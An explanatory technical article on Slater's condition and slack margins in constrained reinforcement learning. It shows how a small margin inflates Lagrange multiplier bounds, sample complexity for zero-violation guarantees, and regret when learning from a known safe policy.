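# Slack Assumptions and Safety Margins in Guarantees for Constrained AI Training

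## What slack is and why training guarantees assume it

Constrained training teaches an AI system to maximise a reward while keeping some measure of safety within a fixed limit. For example, a delivery robot might be trained to finish its rounds quickly while keeping its expected number of collisions low, or a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score of its responses under a cap. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, have proved many guarantees about such training. A typical theorem shows that an algorithm ends up with nearly the best reward the limit permits and oversteps the limit by little or not at all. Most of these theorems assume that at least one way of behaving satisfies the limit with room to spare, called slack. The amount of slack usually appears in a denominator in the guarantee,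 so the guarantee is weak when there is little slack.

### The constrained problem and its price

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the system is in some state and takes an action. The action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions in every state. A language model counts as one, since it maps prompts to responses. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, and S(π) for its safety value, a second total that adds up a safety signal along the way. The task is then to

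maximise R(π) subject to S(π) ≥ b,

where b is the limit. Many papers count harm instead and require an expected cost to stay below a cap; flipping the sign turns one form into the other. Either way the limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce some bad runs, provided that good ones make up for them.

A limit also changes what the best policy looks like. An ordinary decision process with no limit always has an optimal policy that uses no randomness, and one can find it by working backwards from the last step. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that with a limit, the best allowed policy may have to randomise and the backward method may fail.

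Many algorithms get around this by putting a price on safety. They work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ (S(π) − b),

in which the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of safety. Once λ has a value, the limit is gone and an ordinary learning problem remains, whose reward is the old reward plus λ times the safety signal. Engineers can choose λ by hand, but Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that this can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects the chosen weight to the safety value that comes out.

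The alternative is to let the price move during training. The algorithm that Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, analyse is typical. In every round it finds the best policy at the current price and then corrects the price:

new λ = old λ − η (S(π) − b), clipped to the range from 0 to U.

The multiplier, which sets the weight on safety, increases when the policy falls short of the limit and decreases when the policy clears it. Here η is a step size and U is the maximum value of the multiplier. The final output is a mixture, which draws one of the policies from the run at random and follows it.

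This works only if some multiplier λ ≥ 0 gives the Lagrangian problem the same optimal value as the constrained problem, a property known as strong duality. We write d(λ) for the best score any policy can reach in the Lagrangian problem and π* for the best allowed policy. Since π* meets the limit, its safety bonus is never negative, so d(λ) is at least R(π*) for every λ. The optimal multiplier λ* minimizes d(λ), and strong duality holds when d(λ*) = R(π*).

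### Slater's condition

Slater's condition is the assumption that some policy satisfies every constraint strictly. With one constraint, the largest slack any policy can reach is

ζ = (largest possible S(π)) − b,

and the condition requires ζ > 0. This ζ is the Slater margin. With several constraints, one takes for each policy its smallest slack, and ζ is the largest value this can have. The margin is a property of the problem (the available policies, the safety measure, the limit), whatever algorithm one runs on it. The policy that attains it need not be any good at the task: a delivery robot that never leaves its dock may well have the largest slack of all.

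The condition comes from the early years of nonlinear optimisation. *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (Li, 2026), a set of course slides from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), traces it to Morton Slater's 1950 discussion paper for the Cowles Commission at the University of Chicago. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had found conditions under which multipliers certify that a solution is optimal, and William Karush had reached the same conditions in an unpublished 1939 master's thesis. Kuhn and Tucker's version needed differentiable functions, and Slater showed that strict feasibility could replace that requirement. No journal published his paper, but a historical collection reprinted it as *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited* (Slater, 2014).

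TTIC's *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026), the written notes for the same lecture, proves that if a convex problem has a finite optimal value and a strictly feasible point, the primal and dual optimal values are equal and some finite multiplier attains the dual optimum. To see why, let P(ξ) be the best reward obtainable when the limit rises from b to b + ξ. P falls as ξ grows, and λ* is its rate of decrease at ξ = 0, which is the reward lost per unit of additional required safety. When P is concave, its slope is finite everywhere inside the range of ξ where the problem has a solution, but can be infinite at the edge. Slack keeps ξ = 0 inside that range, so λ* is finite.

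Constrained reinforcement learning is not a convex problem in the policy, so the textbook theorem does not apply directly. Paternain, Chamon and their co-authors proved that P is still concave. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Reward and safety are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Two policies that are optimal at different limits can therefore be combined into a third whose reward and safety are the same weighted average of theirs, which makes P concave. With bounded rewards and Slater's condition, strong duality follows. Paternain and colleagues also show that strong duality still nearly holds when the search is restricted to neural networks, provided that the networks can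 approximate every policy closely.

### How the margin bounds the multiplier

Take a strictly feasible policy π₀ with slack ζ. Strong duality gives R(π*) = d(λ*). Since d(λ*) is the best score of any policy at the price λ*, it is at least the score of π₀:

R(π*) = d(λ*) ≥ R(π₀) + λ* ζ.

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π₀)) / ζ.

If the multiplier were any larger, π₀'s slack alone would give it a higher score than the best allowed policy, so the multiplier could not be optimal. The argument also applies to several constraints, and a lemma in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the sum of all the multipliers by 1/ζ.

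R(π*) is unknown before training, and often π₀ is too, so algorithms replace the numerator with the full range of possible reward. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks of H steps with at most one unit of reward per step, which gives a bound of H/ζ (the paper writes γ for the margin). It sets the cap U at twice that bound, 2H/ζ. The doubling leaves a gap between λ* and U, which the proof needs to turn a bound on the Lagrangian objective into a bound on violations.

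An error in estimating the safety value is multiplied by λ in the combined reward. Because λ is capped at U, the accumulated error grows by a factor of 1 + U. Liu and colleagues' bounds on regret (the reward lost during learning compared with the best allowed policy) and on total violation are both proportional to 1/ζ, so halving the margin ζ doubles both bounds.

### Two policies and a limit

A system with only two basic policies illustrates the bound. Policy A has reward 0 and safety value 1.0, while policy B has reward 1 and safety value 0.6. The safety value must be at least 0.8, so B is not allowed on its own. But the system may choose between the policies at random before each run. If it chooses B with probability p, the mixture has reward p and safety value 1.0 − 0.4p, so the best allowed mixture uses each policy half the time. Policy A has the largest slack, 1.0 − 0.8, so ζ = 0.2.

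With multiplier λ, A scores 0.2λ and B scores 1 − 0.2λ. The larger score is smallest when the two are equal, at λ* = 2.5. Both are then 0.5, which is the reward of the best mixture. The bound is also (0.5 − 0)/0.2 = 2.5, so it is exact here.

If the two safety values move closer together, to 0.81 for A and 0.79 for B, and everything else stays the same, the best mixture is still half and half and still earns 0.5. But A now clears the limit by only 0.01, and the scores meet at λ* = 50. Each unit of safety gained now requires giving up twenty times as much reward, because switching entirely from B to A gives up all of B's reward but raises safety by only 0.02, compared with 0.4 before.

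| Safety of A | Safety of B | ζ | Best share of B | λ* | Reward range ÷ ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.801 | 0.6 | 0.001 | about 0.005 | about 5 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the margin ζ is tiny but the true multiplier is still modest, because the best allowed mixture hardly uses B and so earns hardly more than A. A small ζ therefore makes a large multiplier possible but not certain. An algorithm given only the reward range and ζ cannot distinguish this case from one with a large multiplier, so it has to allow for multipliers up to 1,000.

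When λ* is large, a small error in the limit can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose measurement error makes the system train against a limit of 0.805 instead of 0.8. In the roomy case, the best share of B drops from 0.5 to 0.4875, a loss of 0.0125 in reward. In the case with λ* = 50, it drops from 0.5 to 0.25, which halves the reward. A limit of 0.82 would leave that system with no allowed policy. This sensitivity is also why a guarantee of zero violation needs more samples as the slack shrinks.

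"Tight" can describe a binding constraint, which the best policy meets exactly, or a Slater margin near zero, which means that even the safest policy the system could adopt barely clears the limit. A binding constraint is normal and harmless, but a Slater margin near zero causes trouble. The best mixture meets the limit exactly in every row of the table, including the roomy case, where the margin is comfortable and nothing goes wrong. Li gives the general rule that, at the optimum, each multiplier is zero or its constraint binds. A constraint that does not bind therefore has a multiplier of zero, and training could have ignored it.

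### When the margin is exactly zero

The smallest example of failure replaces the policy with a single number x: maximise x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 qualifies, so the optimal value is 0, and since x² is never negative, no point satisfies the constraint strictly. With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the problem becomes maximising x − λx². For λ > 0 the best choice is x = 1/(2λ), with value 1/(4λ). This value approaches 0 as λ grows, so the two optimal values agree. But 1/(4λ) is positive for every finite λ, and at λ = 0 the value is infinite. No finite multiplier attains the optimum, and an algorithm searching for one would keep increasing λ forever. (The notes from TTIC use the same example but minimise x.) Relaxing the constraint to x² ≤ u raises the optimal value to √u, which has the infinite slope at u = 0 that slack rules out.

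Losing Slater's condition does not always have this effect. Minimising x² subject to x² ≤ 0 also leaves no slack, yet every multiplier works, including zero. In worse cases, the optimal values of the original and penalised problems differ. The same lecture notes give the example of minimising e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, with y > 0. The constraint forces x = 0, so the true optimum is 1. In the penalised problem, making x very large and y much larger than x² brings both the objective and the penalty close to 0, so the optimal value is 0 for any multiplier.

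This problem does not arise in textbook CMDPs. With finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a region with flat faces, and reward and safety are linear on it. In the standard discounted and fixed-length settings, the constrained problem is therefore a linear program, without the curvature that caused the failure in the x² example. Any linear program that has a solution also has strong duality and a finite optimal multiplier, even without slack.

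Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, extended this exception to systems that run forever and are evaluated by long-run averages. They make the weak assumption that some policy can connect all the states to which the system keeps returning. The set of occupancy measures may not be convex in this setting, but it is a polytope with some boundary points missing, which is enough for strong duality to hold under feasibility alone. They then use the Slater margin to bound the multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) builds on this theorem and uses the margin for the same purpose.

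Papers on finite CMDPs still assume slack, even though strong duality holds without it, for two reasons. The first is that an algorithm needs a value for U, and the existence of a finite multiplier doesn't provide one. The second is that learning algorithms work with estimates. Let A have safety 0.8 and B 0.6, with the limit at 0.8, so that ζ = 0. Only A is allowed, and every multiplier of 5 or more is optimal. If the system now estimates A's safety at 0.799, no mixture of A and B appears to meet the limit, and the update rule raises the multiplier in every round until it reaches the cap. In the earlier case with slack, the same error would only lower the best reward from 0.5 to about 0.499.

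### Two ways to count violations

An algorithm that is still learning will usually violate the safety limit in some rounds, and guarantees differ in how they total these violations. Suppose the safety value must be at least 0.8, and the policies in three successive rounds have values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The shortfalls are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The net violation is their sum, which is 0 because the two safe rounds offset the unsafe one. The positive violation is the sum of only the positive shortfalls, which is 0.2. If the pattern repeats for 300 rounds, the net violation is still 0, but the positive violation is 20.

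In symbols, with π₁, …, π_K for the policies of K rounds and [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0:

net violation = [Σ (b − S(πₖ))]₊

positive violation = Σ [b − S(πₖ)]₊

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the terms "soft violation" and "hard violation" in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. They note that soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but if hard violation grows slowly, soft violation must too.

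Methods that adjust a multiplier λ are prone to this kind of cancellation. In the roomy two-policy case, B is the best response whenever λ is below 2.5 and A is whenever it is above, so the mixture is a best response only when λ is exactly 2.5. The multiplier rises while B runs and falls while A runs, so the system keeps switching between them, and about every second round violates the limit by 0.2. Averaged over the run, this is the half-and-half mixture, which meets the limit. Net violation is the right measure for a company that only needs the mixture at the end, but clearly not for a robot that collides with people during the B rounds.

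Efroni and colleagues could bound the positive violation for two algorithms that solve a linear program in every round, but only the net violation for two that adjust multipliers. A net bound allows for what they call "error cancellations", and they left open whether a stronger bound was possible for those two algorithms. Even a bound on positive violation limits only the total. Zhou and colleagues, who prove bounds of both kinds, note that neither kind guarantees that each episode is safe while the system is learning.

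### How recent papers state the assumption

Papers from 2026 routinely assume Slater's condition. Zhou and colleagues describe it as "mild in practice and widely used", and Liu and colleagues as "mild and widely adopted". Yu and colleagues treat it as a standard assumption for learning CMDPs. *LOCU* (2026), on training with several constraints at once, also calls it standard, as does *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026), which says it keeps the multipliers within a bounded range. Work on language models now uses the condition too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) steers a model towards helpful and safe responses, and assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. Strong duality then reduces a search over all policies to a search for one number, the multiplier on the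 safety cost.

"Mild" is a fair description of the requirement that ζ be positive. If a limit is achievable, ζ is zero only when the limit exactly equals the highest safety value any policy can reach, and someone who picks a limit without knowing that value would rarely hit it. But both ζ = 0.001 and ζ = 0.2 meet the requirement, and the resulting bounds differ by a factor of 200. Users of these theorems therefore need to know the size of the margin, not just that it is positive.

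Some guarantees need more than the basic slack condition. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), an outer learning problem keeps changing the constraint of an inner one, so the margin has to stay positive for every constraint the outer problem might produce. The paper acknowledges that this is stronger than the usual assumption. It holds if a single policy has enough slack to absorb every change the outer problem can make.

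Papers also differ in what they assume the learner knows. Yu and colleagues give their algorithm the number ζ but no policy that attains it. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), the learner knows one strictly feasible policy and a guaranteed margin for it, but not the Slater margin, which is at least as large. It needs a safe policy to start with because it must respect the limits from the first episode. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues takes ζ as an input, but they show that an estimate within a factor of two is enough, though this requires extra samples, and more of them as ζ falls.

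## How many samples a zero-violation guarantee needs as slack shrinks

Guaranteeing zero violations takes more samples when the slack is smaller, and for one standard setting researchers know almost exactly how many. Vaswani and colleagues proved how many samples their algorithm needs for a CMDP with one constraint, and how many any algorithm needs in the worst case.

In this setting the system runs forever, and a signal received at step t has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Each step's reward and safety signal lie between 0 and 1, so the totals R(π) and S(π), and therefore the margin ζ, are at most 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 this maximum is 100, and events several hundred steps away hardly count. The learner can choose any state and action, and a simulator draws the next state at random from the true probabilities. The learner knows the rewards and safety signals but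 not the transition probabilities, so the amount of data it needs is measured in simulator calls. Mistakes during training do no harm because they happen only in the simulator.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

There are two versions of the task. Both ask for a policy π̂ whose reward comes within ε of the best allowed policy's, R(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − ε. They differ in what they ask of safety:

relaxed feasibility: S(π̂) ≥ b − ε

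strict feasibility: S(π̂) ≥ b

Using the same ε for reward and safety is a convenience, and the two tolerances can differ. Later work has kept these definitions. For instance, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies them to a learner that has no simulator and must gather its data by acting.

The strict feasibility guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ, where the user picks δ, so an unlucky set of samples can still produce a policy that violates the limit. The limit also applies only to an average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it.

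### From simulator calls to a policy

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Call the simulator N times for every pair of state and action, and count how often each next state comes up. The frequencies serve as estimated transition probabilities.
2. Add a small random bonus, between 0 and ω, to the reward of every pair.
3. Combine the estimated probabilities, the altered rewards and a limit b′ into an empirical CMDP, which stands in for the real problem. Setting b′ below b loosens the limit, and setting it above b tightens it.
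4. Run the multiplier updates described earlier on the empirical CMDP for T rounds, starting from λ = 0 and with b′ as the limit. After each update, round λ to the nearest point on a fine grid.
5. Return the mixture of the T policies.

The random bonuses and the grid are there for the proof. The algorithm uses the same samples to choose its policies and to evaluate them, so it might favour policies that look good only through sampling luck. Rounding λ to a grid leaves a finite list of priced problems that can ever arise. The bonuses make ties between actions unlikely, so that in each of those problems the best action in every state wins by a definite gap. With these two devices, Vaswani and colleagues show that N calls per pair estimate the reward and safety values of the final mixture to within about

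1/√(N(1−γ)³),

leaving out constants and logarithms. They note that a method which accepts any planner for the empirical CMDP could also work, but the known analysis then multiplies the number of samples by the number of states.

Read the other way, an accuracy of e takes about 1/((1−γ)³e²) calls per pair. The remaining question is how small e has to be.

### The two bounds

For relaxed feasibility, an accuracy of about ε is enough. The total number of simulator calls is then of the order

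SA / ((1−γ)³ε²),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. (With a policy in brackets, S(π) is still the safety value.) For strict feasibility the accuracy has to be about ε(1−γ)ζ, and putting this in place of ε gives

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

Both formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, among them log(1/δ).

The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for learning without a constraint. So if a designer tolerates small violations, the constraint doesn't increase the growth rate of the number of samples needed. The strict bound is larger by a factor of (1/((1−γ)ζ))². This factor is the square of the bound on the multiplier, which equals the reward range, 1/(1−γ), divided by ζ.

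The table evaluates the two formulas for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is one per cent of the largest possible total.

| Margin ζ (at most 100) | Relaxed: calls per pair | Strict: calls per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 million | 4 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1 | 1 million | 10 billion |

Without the constants, these are not forecasts for any real system. What matters is how the numbers grow down each column.

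As the slack ζ shrinks, computing time grows even faster than the number of samples. Under strict feasibility, the number of rounds T is on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²), so a slack ten times smaller requires ten thousand times as many rounds. The rounds need no new data because they all reuse the samples from step 1.

### Why ζ drops out when small violations are acceptable

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm trains against a looser limit, b′ = b − 3ε/8. A policy that clears b by ζ clears b′ by ζ + 3ε/8, so the permitted violation provides slack of at least 3ε/8 even when the original problem has almost none. The bound on the optimal multiplier becomes proportional to 1/(ε(1−γ)), and the designer can set the cap U from ε alone.

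The looser limit b′ also protects the reward, because π* satisfies it in the empirical model if the safety estimate for π* is off by at most 3ε/8. The algorithm then earns about as much reward as π* or more. The total violation is at most ε, the amount the definition permits: 3ε/8 from loosening the limit, up to 3ε/8 from estimation error, and up to ε/4 from stopping the algorithm after finitely many rounds.

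In the tight version of the two-policy example, the safety values are 0.81 and 0.79 and the limit is 0.8. A tolerance of 0.01 lets the learner run policy B on its own, so it no longer has to find the right balance between two policies it can barely tell apart.

This saving in samples applies only if a shortfall of ε is acceptable. A user who wants violations to stay well below the margin ζ has to choose an ε smaller than ζ. As ζ shrinks, ε must shrink too, so the 1/ε² in the relaxed bound grows just as 1/ζ² would.

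### Why zero violation needs a stricter limit

For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the constraint by training against b′ = b + Δ, with Δ > 0. If safety estimates can be off by e, a policy that appears to reach b + Δ is guaranteed to reach b only when Δ is at least e plus the error remaining after T rounds.

Δ cannot be large either, because a stricter limit costs reward, at a rate of up to λ* per unit of safety. To bound the loss, the proof compares the tightened problem with one whose limit is b − Δ, which π* satisfies even after estimation error. The two limits are 2Δ apart, so the loss is at most 2Δλ*. The safest policy still has at least half of its slack after tightening and estimation error, which gives λ* ≤ 2(1+ω)/(ζ(1−γ)). Together,

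reward lost to tightening ≤ 4Δ(1+ω) / (ζ(1−γ)).

To keep this below a fixed fraction of ε, Δ must be proportional to ε(1−γ)ζ. The estimation errors must be smaller than Δ, so they must also shrink in proportion to ζ. Since the number of samples scales with the inverse square of the allowed error, it grows as 1/ζ².

The paper gives two values for Δ. The theorem uses ε(1−γ)ζ/20, both in the main text and in its restatement in the appendix. The proof sketch and the full proof in the appendix use half that, ε(1−γ)ζ/40. With the smaller value, the proof divides the permitted reward loss into five shares of ε/5: one each for the random bonuses, the tightening and the unfinished optimisation, and two for errors in estimating reward. The larger value would also keep the loss within the permitted amount, since the optimisation error uses only a small part of its share. The discrepancy therefore changes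 a constant but not the growth rate.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the proof gives Δ = 0.0025 for a margin of 10 and Δ = 0.00025 for a margin of 1, on a scale that runs up to 100.

For example, suppose the safety value is the share of runs that pass a safety check, and that this share is near 0.8. After n independent trials, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.8 × 0.2/n). Reducing that error to a tenth of the margin takes about 400 trials when the margin is 0.2 (a standard error of 0.02) and about 160,000 when the margin is 0.01 (a standard error of 0.001). A margin 20 times smaller therefore requires 400 times as many trials.

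### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Vaswani and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility with high probability on every problem needs, on some of them, at least on the order of

SA log(1/δ) / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

simulator calls, when γ is close to 1 and ε and δ are small. This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so the 1/ζ² comes from the task itself and a better algorithm cannot remove it.

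Their appendix explains the reason with a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the learner chooses between actions, called arms. One arm has reward 1/(1−γ) and safety value b − ζ, and the other has reward 0 and safety value b + ζ. This is the two-policy example with rewards on a different scale, where the rewarding arm is policy B and the safe arm is policy A. The best allowed mixture again plays each arm half the time.

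Now let the learner underestimate the safe arm's safety value by ε′ and get everything else right. The half-and-half mixture appears to miss the limit, so the best policy looks forbidden. To satisfy the limit on paper, the learner has to play the safe arm with probability

ζ/(2ζ − ε′) ≈ 1/2 + ε′/(4ζ).

The extra ε′/(4ζ) of probability comes from the rewarding arm, so the loss is about ε′/(4ζ(1−γ)). Keeping this below ε requires ε′ on the order of ε(1−γ)ζ, which is also the size of the tightening. In the two-policy example, underestimating policy A's safety value by 0.001 lowers the reward by about 0.0013 when the margin is 0.2 and by about 0.026 when it is 0.01.

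An error in the opposite direction has a much smaller effect. If the learner overestimates the safe arm by ε′, it plays that arm too rarely, and the true safety value falls short of the limit by about ε′/2, whatever ζ is. So a violation is about as large as the measurement error that causes it, while a loss of reward is larger than the error by a factor that grows as 1/ζ. A learner can risk the small violation under relaxed feasibility, but under strict feasibility it has to err on the side of safety and give up reward, and only better measurement reduces that loss.

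The bandit example also suggests that the constants in the proof are very conservative. The bandit could tolerate an error of about 4ε(1−γ)ζ, which is 160 times the Δ in the full proof. The theorem is a good guide to how sample needs grow, but it gives a poor estimate of how many samples a particular system needs.

The formal proof uses a family of SA + 1 nearly identical CMDPs to create the same difficulty. The system follows a branching tree to one of many endpoints. There it can enter a rewarding state, where it falls short of the limit by an amount proportional to ζ, or a safe state, where it earns nothing and clears the limit by ζ. In the baseline CMDP, one known endpoint has a slightly better rewarding state than all the others. In each of the other CMDPs, one state-action pair elsewhere is even better because it keeps the system in its rewarding state slightly longer.

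That pair raises the safety value by only about ε(1−γ)ζ. The longer stay also earns slightly more reward, but when ζ is of ordinary size this gain is far below ε, so a learner with no safety limit could ignore it. With the limit in place, the higher safety value lets the best policy enter the rewarding state in a larger share of its runs, which adds about ε in reward, so the learner has to find the odd pair. Checking one pair takes about log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε′²) calls with ε′ = ε(1−γ)ζ, and there are SA pairs to check.

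A lower bound of this kind describes the hardest problems with a given margin, and some problems with a thin margin are easy. In the earlier case with safety values of 0.801 and 0.6, always playing the safe policy loses only 0.005 of reward. A learner that knows ζ and has a rough estimate of the unsafe policy's safety value could calculate this and skip the precise measurement.

### Extensions to other settings

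Three papers extend the analysis beyond finite, discounted problems with a single limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows several limits at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) evaluates policies by long-run averages instead of discounted totals. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) covers problems with too many states to sample one by one. In all three, the bound for strict feasibility includes the factor 1/ζ², which disappears when small violations are acceptable.

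| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| One limit, discounted | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
| m limits, discounted | mSA/((1−γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
| One limit, long-run averages | SAL/ε² | SAL/(ζ²ε²) |
| One limit, linear model with d features | d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1−γ)⁶ζ²ε²) |

The strict bound grows with the cube of m, the number of limits (d in the paper), but the cube may come from the method of proof. Buckley and colleagues trace it to the grid of multipliers, whose number of points grows exponentially with m. They point to an earlier algorithm whose bound grows only in proportion to m, though it depends more heavily on 1/(1−γ). They also note that ζ is hard to estimate in practice. Their algorithm accepts any positive number below ζ instead, but the required samples then grow with the inverse square of that number.

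For long-run averages, L is B + H, where B bounds the time the system needs to settle into the states it will keep revisiting, and H bounds how much the starting state can affect the total collected over time. Averages lie between 0 and 1, so the tightening is εζ/32. Wei and colleagues solve the problem by way of a discounted problem in which 1 − γ is proportional to εζ, so a smaller margin also requires the algorithm to plan further ahead. Their upper bounds need an extra assumption that limits how much randomness can build up along a run.

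Their lower bounds also contain 1/ζ². The part that involves H applies to any algorithm, including those that use the data collected so far to choose where to sample next. The part that involves B applies only to algorithms that, like theirs, sample every state-action pair equally often.

In the linear model, each state-action pair has d numerical features, and the rewards, safety signals and transition probabilities are all linear functions of them. The number of samples needed then depends on d, not on the number of states. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that their dependence on d, ε and ζ is the best possible, but they have no matching lower bound. A factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable, though, because any finite problem can be written as a linear one with a separate feature for each state-action pair, so the lower bound for finite problems also applies here.

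Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, made weaker assumptions. Only the values of policies have to be linear in the features, and the simulator can restart only from states it has already visited. They reached strict feasibility with a number of queries polynomial in d and proportional to 1/ε³. The headline rate does not show ζ, although the paper describes ζ as a measure of the problem's difficulty.

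Liu, Yang and Vaswani also compare the role of ζ under relaxed and strict feasibility for any learning method. Suppose a designer combines a standard reinforcement learning method with a separate procedure for measuring safety, each with an error of at most f (relative to the size of the combined reward, in the case of the learning method). Under relaxed feasibility, the policy loses at most 4f of reward and misses the limit by at most 6f. Under strict feasibility, the designer tightens the limit by 4f so that the policy meets the real limit, but the loss of reward can reach 16f/(ζ(1−γ)), and the guarantee holds only if f is at most ζ/6.

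## Learning without violations from a policy known to be safe

A learner with a simulator can try out unsafe policies harmlessly, so only its final policy has to meet the limit. A robot that learns on real streets can do harm in any episode, so every policy it runs must meet the limit. This requires a policy that the designer already knows to be safe, because the learner has no data when it starts. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier proof that, even in simple bandits, no algorithm without such a policy can stay safe in every round and keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. They add that many applications offer a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. For instance, a delivery robot can stay in its dock, and a language model can refuse every request.

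Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study two kinds of learner in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Both learn over K episodes of H steps each, with finitely many states and actions. The constraint caps an expected cost at τ, and a policy's slack is τ minus its expected cost. One learner knows a strictly feasible policy π₀, with expected cost c⁰, and its slack ζ₀ = τ − c⁰. The other knows only that some policy has a slack of a given size. The slack ζ₀ is at most the Slater margin ζ, and equals ζ only if no policy is safer than π₀.

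The goal for the first learner is zero violation, which means that, with high probability, every policy it runs has a safety value of at least b. As before, the limit applies to an average, not to single episodes.

### How OptPess-LP explores

The algorithm for the first learner is OptPess-LP, short for optimism, pessimism and linear programming. In each episode it does the following.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and safety signals from all earlier episodes.
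2. Raise every reward estimate by a bonus and lower every safety estimate by a penalty. Both shrink as 1/√n, where n counts how often the learner has taken that action in that state at that step.
3. Compute the slack of π₀ from the lowered estimates. If it is ζ₀/2 or less, run π₀ again.
4. Otherwise, consider all policies that meet the limit according to the lowered estimates, and run the one with the highest raised reward.

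The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, every policy is at least as safe as its lowered estimate, so step 4 never picks an unsafe policy. The bonus makes the learner favour actions it has rarely tried.

In the roomy two-policy example (safety values of 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, with the limit at 0.8), suppose the learner knows that A is safe with a slack of 0.2, will run for a million episodes and accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure. With the paper's constants, it runs A about 8,800 times before the lowered estimate of A's slack passes 0.1. It then has no data on B, so the penalty on B is huge and step 4 allows B only about 1 per cent of the time. As those few trials supply data, the penalty shrinks and B's share rises towards the optimal half.

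The learner uses the slack of its safe policy, A, to explore. A's expected safety value is far enough above the limit that the learner can run B, a policy it knows nothing about, in a small share of episodes. The mixture still meets the limit, but in any episode where it picks B, the expected safety value is only 0.6.

### What less slack costs

The wait at the start grows quickly as ζ₀ shrinks. In every waiting episode, the lowered estimate understates the slack of π₀ by at least ζ₀/2, so over W such episodes the errors add up to at least Wζ₀/2. But each error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so their sum can grow only about as fast as √W. Both can be true only while W is at most of the order 1/ζ₀². (This is for slacks below 1. For larger ones the paper's bound on the wait grows as 1/ζ₀.)

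After the wait, a second cost appears. The best allowed policy π* may fail the pessimistic test, because the lowered estimates understate its safety value by some amount e. The learner can still mix it with π₀. A mixture that gives π* a share γ is sure to pass if γe is at most (1 − γ)ζ₀/2, so the learner can count on a share of

γ = ζ₀ / (ζ₀ + 2e).

With e = 0.1, this share is one half when ζ₀ is 0.2 and about 9 per cent when ζ₀ is 0.02. To make up for the missing reward, OptPess-LP enlarges its reward bonus by a factor that includes H/ζ₀. The larger bonus keeps the learner trying uncertain actions for longer, which adds to the regret in the same proportion. For slacks below 1, the total regret is at most of the order

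(H³/ζ₀) √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / ζ₀²,

with S states and A actions as before, and without constants and logarithms. Efroni and colleagues' algorithms, which allow violations to accumulate, have a main term that is smaller by a factor of H/ζ₀, the same ratio that bounds the multiplier.

Cutting the slack by a factor of 10 therefore multiplies the main term of the regret bound by 10 and the wait by 100. In the two-policy example, reducing the slack from 0.2 to 0.02 would keep the learner on its safe policy for about 880,000 of its million episodes. With a slack of 0.01, the wait would be about 3.5 million episodes, so the learner would never try the other policy. Regret per episode falls as 1/(ζ₀√K), so with a tenth of the slack, the learner also needs 100 times as many episodes to reach the same regret per episode.

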